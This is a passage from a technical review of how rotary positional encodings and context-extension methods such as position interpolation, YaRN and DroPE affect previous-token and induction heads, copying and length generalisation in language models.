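Developers often extend the context of a trained RoPE model by slowing its rotations, so that a longer text covers the same angles as before. The methods slow different rates, which affects previous-token heads. Position interpolation divides every rate by the extension factor. If the factor is 2, a head whose key is one original rotation step ahead of its query now attends most strongly at lag 2 instead of lag 1. On "A B C A", it would copy the first A to the position of C instead of the position of B, and the induction head would predict C instead of B. Other methods, such as YaRN, reduce the slow rates but leave the fast ones almost unchanged, so the head still attends most strongly at lag 1.

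*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* reports that, under rescaling, heads that attend by position kept their average attention, while a head that attends by content shifted its attention among the tokens of a distant target phrase. At up to twice the original context, YaRN kept perplexity low but performed about as well as a model that discarded the older text, and YaRN could not retrieve a fact placed far back in the context.

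The cosine sum suggests that rescaling alone need not harm an induction head. If the phases are zero, slower rotation usually moves the match's score closer to its maximum. The shift in attention therefore suggests that the content heads in these models also depend on distance.

The paper proposes a different remedy, DroPE, which trains a model with RoPE, removes the encoding, and continues training briefly at the original length. In one experiment, a model trained for 14,000 steps with RoPE and 2,000 without it matched the perplexity of a model that used RoPE for all 16,000 steps. A model trained without positional encoding from the start did worse. DroPE models also retrieved facts from sequences twice their training length more accurately than models with rescaled RoPE.

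One piece of evidence for starting with RoPE is a measurement of the gradient that pushes heads towards the preceding token. At the start of training, this gradient was larger in RoPE models than in NoPE models in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. Initial token embeddings are small and nearly alike, so a NoPE head spreads its attention almost evenly, and averaging similar vectors produces similar vectors for later layers. The paper proves that this keeps the gradient small in NoPE models. The measurement covers only the start of training, so it does not show when previous-token heads form.

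Removing RoPE should disable the first-layer previous-token heads, and no retraining can restore them in that layer. Retraining would have to rebuild them in deeper layers, using position information from the causal mask. The retrieval results do not show whether this happens, because finding a fact in a long text requires a content match but not necessarily a match on the token before the answer.

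A model that uses RoPE in some layers and no positional encoding in others could avoid this loss. An early layer with RoPE would attend to the previous token at any sequence length, and a later layer without it could match content at any distance.

### Copying without an induction circuit

A model can copy a sequence correctly without an induction circuit. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) trained models to copy strings of 1 to 100 zeros and ones and tested them on much longer strings. Matching a single token barely helps locate the token to copy, because about half the tokens in a random string match. The paper's proposed encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives each token two coordinates instead of one, so that the source of every output token is at the same relative position, whatever the input length. Models with 2D-RoPE generalised to longer strings better than models with the usual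 encodings. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer with 2D-RoPE can represent the copying rule. Since one layer is too few for an induction circuit, such a model must copy by position.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* has the closest test of induction itself at new lengths. The task is to predict the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The paper's theory rates an encoding by whether a rule based on position alone could solve a task at unseen lengths. Every encoding gets a 0 on this task, because the answer's position depends on the content. Yet two-layer models with four heads per layer scored up to 0.84 at length 60. The paper corrects the prediction by adding a second criterion for content matches combined with a fixed shift, which is how an induction circuit works. The result shows that induction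 can carry over to longer sequences, but it measures only the models' output and does not identify the heads that produced it.

The number of induction heads is also a poor substitute for measuring copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a separate copying component to a transformer's output and tests the models on repeated random sequences. With sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, but still copied better. At 2,048 tokens, a length it had been trained on, the standard model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the copied part, worse than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. A failure beyond the training length may therefore have started within it, so a test of length generalisation has to measure copying at the longest trained lengths first.
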